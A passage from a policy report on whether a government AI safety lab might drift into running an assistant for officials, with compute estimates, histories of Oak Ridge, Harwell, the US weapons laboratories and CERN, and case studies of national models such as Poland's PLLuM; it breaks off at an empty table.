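The lab would also have to attract users. Lu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held 88 percent of the market for models used in business software in 2025. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires officials to use the public model it paid for, and both also use commercial models. If a lab's assistant is merely adequate, many officials will probably try it and then return to the tools they used before, as most of NIPRGPT's users may have done.

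Low prices and better products therefore relieve much of the pressure on a lab, but they may not last. At high volumes, a subscription can cost more than running a system in-house, and a foreign supplier can change its terms or lose permission to serve the customer. A lab's own equipment can also give it a reason to build a model. Switzerland decided to train a public model after launching Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips. A safety lab might consider doing the same if it had new machines sitting idle between experiments.

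Lu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a government to reconsider its choice, such as a large price rise or a change in a supplier's policy. A government that did this would be more likely to decide openly who should provide its assistant.

### How much computing an assistant would need

Suppose 200,000 officials, more than a third of the British civil service, each make 20 requests a day. Models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If a request and its answer total 3,000 tokens, the officials need 12 billion tokens a day.

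A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. At 12 billion tokens a day, the total is 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ a second. If a chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of a leading chip's theoretical maximum, the assistant uses about 140 chips on average.

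Officials don't spread their requests evenly over 24 hours. If they made all their requests within eight hours, the lab would need about 420 chips during that time. The table shows the same calculation for other patterns of use.

| Use by 200,000 officials | Chips, averaged over 24 hours | Chips, if all the work falls within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chat at GenAI.mil's early rate | 2 | 6 |
| Chat, 20 requests a day | 140 | 420 |
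| As above, but a tenth of officials use agents | 820 | 2,500 |
| All officials use agents | 7,000 | 21,000 |

The first row suggests that 20 requests a day is a generous assumption. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts by 22 May 2026. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or one every four days. Many people had joined only recently, so regular users must have asked more often, and prompts that come with long documents use far more than 3,000 tokens. Even with ten times the computing per prompt, 200,000 users prompting at the average rate would need only about 20 chips on average. Redbox use was also light, with some 6,000 users sending 1.3 million messages over its whole life, or about 220 each.

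A busy chat service would take about 8 percent of the Isambard-AI supercomputer's roughly 5,400 chips during working hours, which a research programme could probably tolerate. The same service would take up most or all of the much smaller cluster that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for CAISI. The type of machine also matters. Bullock said that neither the Air Force laboratory's supercomputers nor its commercial suppliers had the kind of computing that NIPRGPT needed.

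Chat needs so few chips that a director could make a tempting financial case for it. Licences for 200,000 officials at $30 a month would cost $72 million a year, while renting 420 chips at $2.50 an hour would cost about $9 million. The lab could claim to save the government more than $60 million a year, but only by leaving out the cost of training the model. The licences also cover links to email and documents, technical support and regular new models. A department that wanted only chat could buy it by the token. At $2 per million tokens, 12 billion tokens a day would cost about $6 million over 250 working days, less than the lab's chips. The Incubator did something similar with Redbox, holding one large account with the companies instead of thousands of individual licences.

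Agents need far more computing than chat. An agent preparing a briefing may search for documents, read them, write a draft and check it, and at each step the model may process much of the earlier text again. If agents used 50 times as many tokens as chat, serving all 200,000 officials would take about 7,000 chips on average, more than Isambard-AI has. If all that work fell within an eight-hour day, the machine would be full once about a quarter of the officials had switched to agents.

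Some of this demand already exists. GenAI.mil had hosted more than 870,000 agent sessions by May 2026. If each session used 50 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, the sessions would have used about three-quarters as much computing as all 57 million prompts. The multiple could be much lower for simple tasks or much higher for long ones.

A lab could reduce the load by giving agents a smaller model, storing text they have already processed, or running less urgent tasks at night. The night schedule would help officials more than researchers, though, because a large training run can last for weeks and needs its chips around the clock. The lab might not notice the shift from chat to agents until its machines had no spare capacity, because it might add agents in a routine update to the chat assistant it had agreed to provide, where users could see them as just another button.

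## National laboratories that took on outside customers

Since the Second World War, Oak Ridge, Harwell and the American weapons laboratories have taken on outside customers who wanted something their machines or staff could produce. Outsiders also wanted the World Wide Web, which was invented at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but CERN handed its development to others. None of these laboratories worked on AI safety, but their histories are long enough to show what happened to the original research.

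| Laboratory | Original mission | Who wanted outside customers | Formal approval | What became of the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Learning to make plutonium for bombs | Its scientists, then its sponsor | A law of August 1946 | The wartime task was over, but the sponsor kept making weapons |
| Harwell | Atomic energy research | Ministers, as atomic work declined | An act of 1965 | It shrank, and Harwell is now a decommissioning site |
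| US weapons laboratories | Designing nuclear weapons | The laboratories, Congress and the White House | A law of 1989 | It continued, in a different form |
| CERN | Particle physics | The Web's developers | None; managers refused the posts | It continued, with a new collider |

### Isotopes from Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project built a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943 to learn how to produce plutonium. It could also make radioisotopes, unstable atoms whose radiation helps doctors trace a substance through the body or treat a tumour. Before the war, physicists had made tiny amounts of them in cyclotrons and shared them informally. The reactor could make far more, and by 1946 its wartime task was over.

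Manhattan Project scientists proposed supplying isotopes to civilians. According to the historian Angela Creager in Inside Science's *A Forgotten Legacy*, they hoped a peaceful use would help take atomic energy out of military hands. An article in *Science* advertised about 100 isotopes in June 1946, before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It authorised the distribution of reactors' "byproduct materials", and the first shipment took place the next day in front of dozens of reporters, according to *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009). The shipment went to a cancer hospital in St Louis, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The decision to supply outside users was made openly, since the law authorised it before they received anything, but only a day before. The staff already had a catalogue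 and a summer's worth of waiting orders.

A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the programme at the end of 1946 and began to expand it. It advertised, sold some of the most popular isotopes below cost and trained scientists to handle them. *Life Atomic* (Creager, 2013) reports that it had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments by 1955, or roughly 7,000 a year. Downs expected demand for a free service to grow by itself, but the Commission worked hard to create demand for its isotopes.

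The Commission's main business was nuclear weapons, and it saw medical isotopes as a way to separate atomic energy from war in the public mind, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The isotopes were also useful in foreign policy. The Commission at first sold nothing abroad, and by mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research and therapy. In August the commissioners voted four to one to allow exports. The majority thought a refusal would give unfriendly countries a "propaganda weapon", and knew that Canada's first reactor had just started up. According to an internal paper, the applications would also reveal what foreign scientists were working on. By the end of 1948 the Commission had sent 356 shipments abroad, about 90 percent of them for medicine or physiology.

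The programme also drew criticism in Congress. At hearings in 1949, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper objected to a shipment of radioactive iron to a Norwegian defence laboratory, which wanted it for research on steel. He argued that this went beyond the medical and biological research the president had announced. Creager writes that the hearings, which also covered other complaints, damaged the Commission's leaders. But the Commission kept its policy, and in 1951 it voted to sell isotopes abroad for industrial use as well. A safety lab that announced a model for one narrow public purpose could expect similar disputes over which uses that purpose covered.

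Isotopes did not displace the Commission's weapons work. They were an easy product to add because a hospital needed little more from the reactor once it had its sample, whereas an AI assistant uses the lab's chips every time it answers a question. The harder conflict may have been between promotion and safety. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, Creager planned to examine whether the Commission's commitment to civilian benefits had weakened its protection of isotope users and experimental subjects. The abstract doesn't include an answer, but the same question would arise for a safety lab that promoted its own model.

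### Harwell's new customers

Britain founded its atomic research establishment at Harwell in 1946. Longstaff's *Harwell moves into contract research* (1973) says it was originally a "one-purpose laboratory", with the British government as its only major customer. It also sold isotopes, and within a year of its first exports it was exporting more than Oak Ridge, but these were still atomic products.

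Section 4 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 let the minister of technology require the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Harwell, to do research outside atomic energy. He had to consult the Authority but didn't need its agreement. In April 1965 the minister, Frank Cousins, said the power would make the Authority's skills and equipment available to industry, especially exporters, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1965).

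The first projects were small. Cousins told Parliament in November that they would cost £458,000 that year, about 1 percent of what the Authority spent on civil nuclear research (Hansard, 1965). Desalination accounted for £278,000 of this, and the rest included a medical centrifuge and a design study for a satellite's instruments. Most of the staff on these projects worked on them part-time.

By 1974 about half of Harwell's staff worked under contract to government departments and companies, as part of a new mission to make British industry more competitive. *Redeployment and diversification at Harwell* (Gummett and Gibbons, 1978) traces the change to a declining atomic workload. The growth can't be measured exactly, because the 1965 figure covers all the Authority's sites and the later one covers only Harwell, but it was clearly large. Parliament didn't need to pass a second act to allow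 it, because the first had approved this kind of work without settling how much of it Harwell should do.

Some of the new work was close to running a service. About 50 organisations in five countries subscribed to Harwell's information on heat transfer and fluid flow, and the subscription included a limited amount of private advice. Harwell also analysed clients' samples with X-rays, using computers to produce the reports quickly. Longstaff says most of the scientists accepted the pressures of the market with enthusiasm, but he was a Harwell insider writing for possible customers, and Gummett and Gibbons mention difficulties without specifying them. Longstaff also reports that basic nuclear research was taking up less of the staff's effort, though work on reactors remained substantial.

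The commercial results were mixed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Harwell's scientists helped develop catalysts for car exhausts in the 1970s, but Harwell earned little from them even though they became a huge industry. Its successor company, AEA Technology, eventually had 11 businesses, only four directly connected with nuclear power. The government privatised the company in 1996, while the public Authority kept the site and responsibility for its old waste, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nuclear Restoration Services, the public body that now looks after Harwell, describes it as a hub for decommissioning expertise.

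Harwell looks like a case of the goal succession that Sills described, except that ministers chose much of the new goal. The atomic research was declining anyway, so the outside customers probably did not displace it. Their work gave the staff something else to do, which made the laboratory easier to keep open.

### The weapons laboratories after the Cold War

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain America's nuclear weapons. When the Cold War ended, they faced smaller weapons budgets and, soon after, a halt to nuclear testing. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 1998 that the labs had diversified substantially to keep their best people and facilities.

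Others also wanted the laboratories to diversify. The American Prospect (1992) argued for investing in technologies that served a broader idea of national security, including the environment. President Clinton wanted publicly funded research to do more for American competitiveness. The Scientist's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships* reports that the three laboratories soon had more than 100 agreements with carmakers, textile firms and other companies.

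In 1989 Congress authorised the laboratories to enter cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a laboratory and a company do a project together and usually share the cost, but the laboratory can't pay the company. From 1991 Congress provided money specifically for such partnerships. GAO found in 1994 that the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, wanted to publicise this work partly to justify continued funding for it.

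GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) gives the following figures. The money went to the weapons laboratories and factories, but the agreements cover the 12 department laboratories that worked most with companies.

| Fiscal year | Dedicated money for weapons sites | Active CRADAs | Agreements in which the customer paid the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $49 million | 194 | 350 |
| 1995 | $214 million | 1,088 | 424 |
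| 1996 | $100 million | 1,111 | 604 |
| 1998 | $56 million | 838 | 917 |
| 2001 | 0 | 606 | 1,527 |

The number of CRADAs rose and fell with the subsidy, usually after a short delay. Many ended early or never started once companies learned that they would have to pay most of the laboratory's costs. But work in the last column, where a laboratory does a set job for a paying customer, grew more than fourfold. This work was generally less useful to the laboratories, because their scientists seldom worked closely with the customer's and the laboratory normally got no rights to the results. After the subsidy ended, the laboratories therefore kept working for outside customers but moved from joint research towards something more like an ordinary service. Agreements for this kind of work must not put a laboratory in direct competition with private firms, a restriction that comes with its status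 as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

### The Galvin report

In 1994 the energy secretary's advisers set up a panel under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, to consider the future of ten of the department's laboratories. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), called it ironic that the laboratories were "searching so hard for 'new missions'" when important work remained in their old ones. The panel thought the laboratories already had more money than that work required and could not expect to stay the same size by claiming new tasks.

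The panel concluded that industrial competitiveness "has no place as a stand-alone mission", though companies could benefit from the by-products of the laboratories' work on security, energy and the environment. It sorted projects by how soon they would produce something usable and by whether they fell within the department's traditional fields. It expected the best results from long-term research within those fields and the worst from short-term development outside them, because developing a product requires constant contact with its users, and the laboratories lacked that contact.

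An office assistant would be in the least promising group for a safety lab, because it is a product for immediate use in a field unrelated to safety. A tool that checked other departments' AI agents for dangerous behaviour would be much closer to the lab's mission. The comparison with weapons laboratories is imperfect, because a safety lab could get to know officials in its own government more easily than a weapons laboratory could get to know the textile market.

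Some of the panel's other criticisms would apply almost directly to a safety lab with users. The department judged its partnerships partly by counting new CRADAs, which measured how busy the laboratories were but not what they had achieved. Some projects reportedly took staff away from their main work or money from basic research. Companies were often attracted by the subsidy, and the laboratories sometimes competed with private firms while using public money.

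The panel thought laboratory directors should be free to start small projects at the edge of their mission, but that an unrelated project should find another sponsor or move to the private sector once it outgrew the director's limited discretionary budget. Under this rule, a safety lab could run a pilot with forty officials but would have to hand it over before it became a supported service.

Physics Today noted that most of the panel's 23 members were company executives and academic scientists, and that they opposed the Clinton administration's plans. Companies and universities compete with the national laboratories for research money, so these members had some stake in the outcome. But the panel also said the laboratories were essential and should do more basic science.

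Congress began to phase out the special money in fiscal 1996, and that March the department closed its headquarters office for technology transfer on Congress's orders. The Galvin report may have encouraged this, but Congress had its own reasons to cut spending. The laboratories' original work survived, and the weapons laboratories now had the demanding job of keeping the remaining weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. Outside customers remained a sideline. Even in 1995, when CRADA funding from all sources peaked at just over $500 million, it was less than a tenth of the roughly $6 billion a year that the ten laboratories cost.

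### CERN and the World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the Web in March 1989 to help physicists share information. The software was available to colleagues on some of CERN's computers in March 1991, and he announced it on internet newsgroups that August. In five months it went from a tool for the lab's staff to one anyone could use, a faster change than any of the government assistants made. By the end of 1994 the Web had 10 million users and 10,000 servers, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*.

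Berners-Lee and his colleague Robert Cailliau wanted CERN to lead the Web's development, which they estimated would require about 35 software developer posts. According to Wenninger (2013), in *An eye-witness report on how the WWW came about*, CERN's managers refused because the member states wanted to cut staff costs to free money for a new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The states' delegates argued that specialised computing institutes could take over the Web.

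Before rejecting the task, CERN looked for outside funding. Cailliau asked the European Union about funding as early as 1992 or 1993, and CERN later applied for a European grant to form a consortium with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wenninger approached a European commissioner and the German post office without success. In April 1993 CERN made the Web's source code free for anyone to use, so others could develop it without waiting for CERN to find the money.

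W3C, a consortium to manage the Web's standards, was formed at MIT in 1994, and Berners-Lee moved there that year. He had asked whether CERN could match MIT's offer to make him director, and Wenninger advised him to take the MIT post. CERN's governing council approved the collider in December 1994. CERN had decided that developing the Web further was outside its primary mission, and in January 1995 it and the European Commission invited INRIA, France's national computing research institute, to take over the European side of the work. INRIA became W3C's first European host that April.

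Wenninger's account is valuable because he took part in the decisions, but he wrote it almost twenty years later, and some details differ from CERN's own account. He remembers 600 people at the first Web conference, while CERN gives 380. The two accounts agree on the main point, that CERN gave up the Web as it was committing itself to the collider.

### What separated CERN from the others

Unlike the other laboratories, CERN had a secure main mission. It had not yet won approval for its next machine, but nobody doubted that it existed to do particle physics. Harwell had less and less atomic work, the weapons laboratories had lost much of their Cold War purpose, and Oak Ridge's reactor had done its wartime job, so these laboratories needed other work for their staff and machines.

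At CERN, Web development also competed with the collider for money. The member states would rather have cut every Web developer's post, so managers had to face the cost at once. A safety lab would have a similar reason to refuse users who needed the same chips as an approved experiment, but nobody inside the lab would have much reason to object to their using idle chips.

INRIA was a willing and capable recipient. ERCIM News (1995) lists INRIA's earlier research on hypertext and internet protocols, and companies founded on its technology already made software for the Web. MIT's interest went back further. According to a W3C chronology, an MIT professor at a seminar in September 1993 suggested MIT's computing laboratory to Berners-Lee as a possible host for a consortium.

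Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. CERN also had the advantage that the Web ran on thousands of computers belonging to other people, so users lost nothing when CERN withdrew. A safety lab could withdraw in the same way if it released an open-weight model, but if the weights were too dangerous to release, it would need a recipient whose computers were as secure as its own. CERN's refusal also depended on not getting outside money. If Brussels had paid for 35 posts in 1993, CERN might have kept the Web, and a safety lab might keep a popular assistant if another department offered to pay for it.

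Conditions in Britain were similar in 2023, when AISI left the public-sector work to its parent department. Another government body or a private company could take the role INRIA had. But the lab might have no competing claim on its resources, particularly if it had just finished training a model and had no other large experiment ready.

### How far the comparison carries

The weapons laboratories belonged to a system that employed about 27,000 scientists and technicians, according to The American Prospect, and closing even one would have hurt the surrounding region. AISI has a far smaller and more employable staff, so it would be under much less pressure to find new tasks just to save jobs.

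Oak Ridge, Harwell and the weapons laboratories all had legal authority to do outside work before the main growth in that work. They are therefore poor evidence that a laboratory can acquire its first users without anyone noticing, but better evidence that, once a law permits outside work in general terms, the kinds of customer can multiply or a 1 percent sideline can grow into a large part of the laboratory.

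The choice of cases could mislead in a more basic way, because a laboratory that turned away its first outside request and went back to its experiments would leave little to write about. Historians write about Oak Ridge's isotopes because they transformed medicine, and people know about CERN's 35 refused posts because the Web became important.

These histories can suggest how a safety lab might come to serve users but not how likely this is, because historians may be more likely to write about laboratories that took on customers. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 100 laboratories had something outsiders wanted, and ten of them took on customers. If historians described eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, two-thirds of the published cases would be about laboratories with customers, even though only a tenth of laboratories had any.

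The American figures have the same problem. GAO counted 23 Energy Department laboratories in 1998, but its 2002 survey covered only the 12 that had worked most with companies. GAO explained that the others were small, did classified work, or studied subjects with few immediate commercial uses, such as particle physics and nuclear fusion. A safety lab would resemble many of the excluded laboratories until it had its own model that could draft a letter, which would make it more like the 12 in the survey.

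Comparing the same laboratories over time is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on which institutions became famous. GAO found that after 1996, the number of CRADAs fell most at the laboratories that had relied heavily on the special money. At the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the number rose from 14 to 21 over the next five years. Most of its agreements were funded by an energy programme whose mission already included working with industry.

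## Publicly built language models that reached government users

Since 2023, several governments have commissioned or supported their own language models, and officials or the public now use some of them to answer questions. Most of the builders had no safety mandate. Their job was to make a model that others could use, so adoption by a ministry is a success for the programme rather than a drift from its purpose.

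Poland is the exception, because the research centre that coordinates the use of the Polish model in public administration also acts as the country's AI safety institute. The model is far from the frontier, but this is the closest case so far to a government safety lab serving users with a model it helped build.

### Poland's PLLuM

PLLuM, the Polish Large Language Model, is a family of 18 open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to late 2022, when researchers at Wrocław University of Science and Technology tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks and found its Polish weak. The university formed a consortium of six institutions, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs agreed in 2023 to fund it. Full-scale work began in early 2024, and the first models came out a year later.

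Government use seems to have been planned before there were any users. Kocoń and colleagues list public-sector applications as one of three purposes, alongside research and business. They wrote this in November 2025, so it is weaker evidence of the ministry's original intention than a founding document would be. But their development plan also included an assistant for public administration, and the consortium built a prototype that answered citizens' questions.

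In February 2025 the ministry began funding a second project, HIVE AI, to put the models into use. NASK, a state research institute for computer networks and cybersecurity, took over leadership from the university. NASK's *Development and pilot implementation of large language models in Polish public administration* describes the new project as "moving from a strictly research phase to an implementation phase". The project cost PLN 18,983,055, or about $5 million, for just over ten months, according to OPI PIB, another state institute in the consortium.

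The public got PLLuM before most officials did. At the end of December 2025, the government added a PLLuM assistant to mObywatel, the state's app for identity documents and public services. Wprost's *Rewolucja w mObywatelu. Wirtualny Asystent ułatwi życie* reports that the assistant answers from official websites and links to its source each time. It can explain which form to use but can't make official decisions. Its makers called it an early version that might still make mistakes.

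By August 2026 people had had more than 730,000 conversations with the assistant and exchanged over 1.1 million messages, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny*. That is about 1.5 messages per conversation, so most people seem to ask one question and leave. NASK did not know exactly how many answers were wrong and learned of problems mainly from users. This is surprising for a public service (stage 4), particularly one with safety researchers behind it.

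An assistant for officials is at an earlier stage. The digital ministry has been piloting it since July 2026, and the government's legal office was due to receive it next, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe*. It can search and analyse the law, compare versions of a document, summarise documents and remove personal details from them. In one test it removed every date, including the document's date of issue. Testers enter a legal problem, receive two or three answers and mark the one closest to the actual law. The deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said whoever signs a document will be responsible for its contents.

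NASK hopes that in 2027 this assistant will be every official's first-choice AI tool. It also plans to connect the assistant to Polish offices' document management systems. If both happen, a pilot (stage 2) will have become a supported service (stage 3) within about a year and a half.

Some local governments already use PLLuM without waiting for the assistant. Gdynia uses it to answer residents' queries, and the town of Międzyzdroje uses it to extract data from documents. Nobody knows how widely the model is used, because its open licence lets anyone run it without telling its builders.

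### A safety centre with a service to develop

In December 2024 NASK turned its AI division into a centre for research on AI safety. The Polish name can also mean AI security, and OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Security Research Centre at the Research and Academic Computer Network* (2025) describes the centre's focus as cybersecurity and the safe use of AI. Its director, Szymon Łukasik, described its main tasks more broadly as developing and introducing new AI technologies, with particular attention to safe and transparent methods in areas such as public administration. NASK was then mainly responsible for the safety of the PLLuM models, according to Inwestycje.pl's *W NASK powstał ośrodek badań nad bezpieczeństwem AI*.

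The centre's role in PLLuM grew within months. Science in Poland's *NASK* reports that, after the models' release in February 2025, the centre was to coordinate their further development and their introduction into public administration. Spider's Web's *OpenAI prosi Polaków o pomoc. Pomożemy kontrolować sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the centre was also acting as Poland's AI safety institute.

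A group that had made other people's models safer thus became responsible for getting officials to use them. Most of the evidence suggests that this was an open decision, although it looks like mission creep. The title of the ministry's grant included pilots in public administration, and the grant came ten months before the assistant appeared in mObywatel. Łukasik's description of the centre's tasks also included introducing AI, though it was broad enough to cover almost any service.

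Poland may have reached this arrangement in the opposite order from a drifting lab. The centre grew out of a division that already worked on AI tools, and it seems to have become the national safety institute later. A government could therefore end up with a safety institute that serves users by giving the safety job to people who already build models. Rules that stop a research lab from taking on users would not prevent this, because the model builders would already have users.

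The centre uses the same equipment for both of its jobs. In March 2026 NASK started a supercomputer with 96 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost the digital ministry PLN 30 million. Skiba, in *Superkomputer uruchomiony. "W służbie państwu i obywatelom"*, reports that its uses include testing the safety of models and building tools for the state. The public chatbot's users sent about 4,600 messages a day in its first eight months. On the assumptions used earlier for a civil-service assistant, a 70-billion-parameter model could answer them all with about a tenth of one chip on average. Training the next version would compete with the machine's other uses much more than answering these messages would.

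The centre also has an awkward relationship with the companies it tests. On 23 October 2026 NASK and OpenAI announced an agreement under which the centre will help look for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, but will not be able to approve or block a release. OpenAI signed even though it sells assistants to governments and NASK is developing one for the Polish government. OpenAI may have felt that a modest Polish-language assistant was no threat, but it might be more concerned about a safety lab with a frontier model.

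### Builders that handed over the model

Kazakhstan more completely separated building the model from operating it. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University built KazLLM between April and December 2024, after a formal request from the government. It made versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both based on Meta's Llama 3.1. A private telecommunications company lent it eight servers, which would normally hold 64 chips in total, and a private fund paid for the team.

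ISSAI (2026) says the institute's task was to build KazLLM, which others could use in services such as a government assistant or a teaching tool. The institute says it was not involved in building or operating those services. At the end of December 2024, the university licensed the model to Astana Hub, a technology park. ISSAI also put the model in an open repository, where many researchers have downloaded it.

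Transferring KazLLM kept ISSAI from becoming a service provider, but it left no one clearly responsible for improving the model. Nobody asked the institute to develop it further. In February 2026 the institute did not know whether anyone was using the model in a service, and it suggested that new state supercomputers might run it if they had spare capacity.

Taiwan's TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine) is another case in which the builder need not run the service. The National Science and Technology Council, a government body, began the project in 2023. ISSAI describes TAIDE's aims as keeping data secure in Taiwan and reducing outside political bias, which many Taiwanese associate with Chinese models. In April 2024, the team released a 7-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 2, and soon after, an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.

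The developers trained TAIDE for office work such as writing letters, summarising and translating between Chinese and English. Officials do these tasks every day, so government use would be a natural result of the original plan. Agencies and companies can download the model and run their own copies, so the Council can have government users without operating a help desk.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on Alps, the public supercomputer described earlier, whereas TAIDE and KazLLM were adapted from companies' models. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights.

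The team presented Apertus as a base for researchers, companies and public bodies to build on. From the start, the telecommunications company Swisscom offered it to business customers, and a separate non-profit project offered it to the public. If a canton ran its own copy, the two universities' purpose and duties would not change.

Open release does not fit neatly into the five stages of deployment, because the builder may still be doing only research while another organization uses the model to run a public service.

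### South Korea's division of labour

In South Korea, the state deploys models that companies build. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five company-led teams, including Upstage, LG AI Research and Naver, to compete for public support in developing national models. By May 2026, models from those three companies were in use in public administration or due to be, according to Digital Today.

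The science ministry planned to use Upstage's model to look for duplicate projects and prepare drafts in reviews of the national research budget. Two ministries also built a shared platform that lets central and local government use several companies' models. The city of Paju uses LG's model to handle complaints, and Busan has an assistant based on Naver's. Naver's technology also makes regular check-in calls to about 50,000 people, many of them elderly and living alone.

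These are supported services (stages 3 and 4) that the government set out to have. Serving customers is also the companies' ordinary business, so they have no research mandate to drift from. If one model falls behind, a ministry can switch to another on the platform without closing a laboratory or offending the minister who founded it. The drawback is that the state depends on private suppliers, but they are at least subject to Korean law.

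South Korea shows that a government can have domestic models in its offices without asking a public lab to supply them. Other countries may find this approach hard to copy, because few have several companies able to train competitive models. Kazakhstan's government turned to a university partly because private firms there spend little on research. Britain is in between. Cosine is planning a sovereign model, but Britain has fewer competing developers than South Korea.

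### A public-service chatbot in Portugal

In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon tested whether a chatbot running on local machines could match one from a large technology company. They worked with the agency responsible for gov.pt, the Portuguese government's website, and compared their own system with the site's official assistant. That assistant opened in January 2025 to help people find the right service among more than 2,300, from passports to pensions.

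Their chatbot first checks whether a question concerns public services. If it does, the system searches copies of the government's web pages and gives the model up to three relevant documents along with the question. The model, Gervásio 70B, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training in European Portuguese. The team stored its parameters at lower precision to reduce its memory use to about 48 gigabytes.

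The researchers prepared 146 questions, then made a wordier version of each to see whether extra detail confused the systems. Most had answers on the website, and the rest were outside its scope. Another AI model scored each response from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched a reference answer.

| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with document search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
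| Official gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with document search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

Branco and colleagues call their own system the top performer, but the two leading systems scored almost the same. The scores came from Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Gervásio 70B is based, and may have been biased toward answers phrased in Llama's own style. A panel of Portuguese officials would have been a better judge, though slower and more expensive.

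The local system also wrongly rejected about 6 percent of legitimate questions as unrelated to public services. In a separate test with 61 inappropriate questions, it refused all but one, while the official assistant refused all of them.

Speed was a bigger weakness. The researchers ran the model on ten Nvidia L40 chips, which are much cheaper than those used to train frontier models. With 100 people using it at once, a typical response of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, took 23 seconds. With 500 people, it took a minute. The 8-billion-parameter version took about one second with 100 users, but its answers were much worse. A national service would need more chips at busy times than the experiment used.

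Branco and colleagues conclude that a government agency could comfortably cover the costs, but they give no price. If each chip cost $8,000, ten would cost $80,000, plus servers, electricity and staff. That would leave out most of the expense of creating the model, because Meta had already trained Llama and released it for free. A better version of the chatbot might depend on Meta training and releasing another free model.

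For a narrow service with good official documents, such as explaining how to renew a passport, a government can probably get adequate quality by adapting an open-weight model instead of using a safety lab's frontier model. The experiment is much weaker evidence about general office work, since it tested only questions about public services.

### Whether officials would choose them

These models are well behind the best commercial models of late 2026. KazLLM, for example, fell behind after a strong start. In December 2024 its larger version almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, on tests in Kazakh. Over the next 13 months, OpenAI released about five major new versions and the Chinese company Alibaba about seven, by ISSAI's count, while KazLLM's builders had no commission to update their model.

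NASK's choice of tools also shows the gap. Its cybersecurity team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to find six flaws in the software of a widely used brand of network equipment. Attackers could have combined some of them to take over a device without logging in. PLLuM was not built for this work, and a model like it probably couldn't do it.

NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, said in September 2026 that PLLuM was excellent at simple questions whose answers are easy to find on websites, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Radosław Nielek*. He argued that for ordinary conversations, careful adaptation and good integration increasingly matter more than having the most advanced model. NASK planned to refine PLLuM and train it to read images, but not to make it larger in the near future.

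Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, also thinks smaller, specialised systems offer the best chances. He told Jasiński in *Prof. Piotr Sankowski* that competing with the large American and Chinese companies would require a joint European effort.

Officials with a free choice would therefore probably use a commercial assistant for difficult or varied work. But many users of public models don't choose them. People who open mObywatel get PLLuM because the government put it there, and they probably don't care which model wrote the answer as long as it's right. A Polish official may also prefer the state's assistant for a routine letter if it is built into the document system and connected to databases of court rulings. The state's assistant can also handle confidential files on closed government systems, which may matter more to a cautious department than how well it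 writes.

Officials might want a safety lab's frontier model even without these advantages, because it would be good enough to compete with the products they use at home. The modest appeal of today's national models is therefore little reassurance about drift. Even PLLuM, a much weaker model, had hundreds of thousands of conversations with users once a ministry added it to a popular app.

### Planned use and drift

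There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a lab began serving government without planning to. The same is true of other national models. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sweden's GPT-SW3 was partly a response to an ageing population, which would leave public bodies short of staff to process text. A hospital group later tested the model on medical records, much as its developers had hoped.

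The cases are more useful for showing who runs the service after the model is built. Builders in Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Switzerland could leave running the service to others because they released or licensed the model. In Poland, the same institute trains the model, tests the officials' assistant and plans its expansion, so growth in one job can affect the others.

Outside Poland, none of these builders is a safety institute. They set out to make models, and none of the models is at the frontier, so their histories can't show whether a lab founded only for safety research would resist its first users. Even the mandate of NASK's centre, in Poland, included introducing AI. The table sorts the work of these builders, and of the state bodies in South Korea, into the five stages.

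| Case | Stage reached | Was government use planned? | Separate operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
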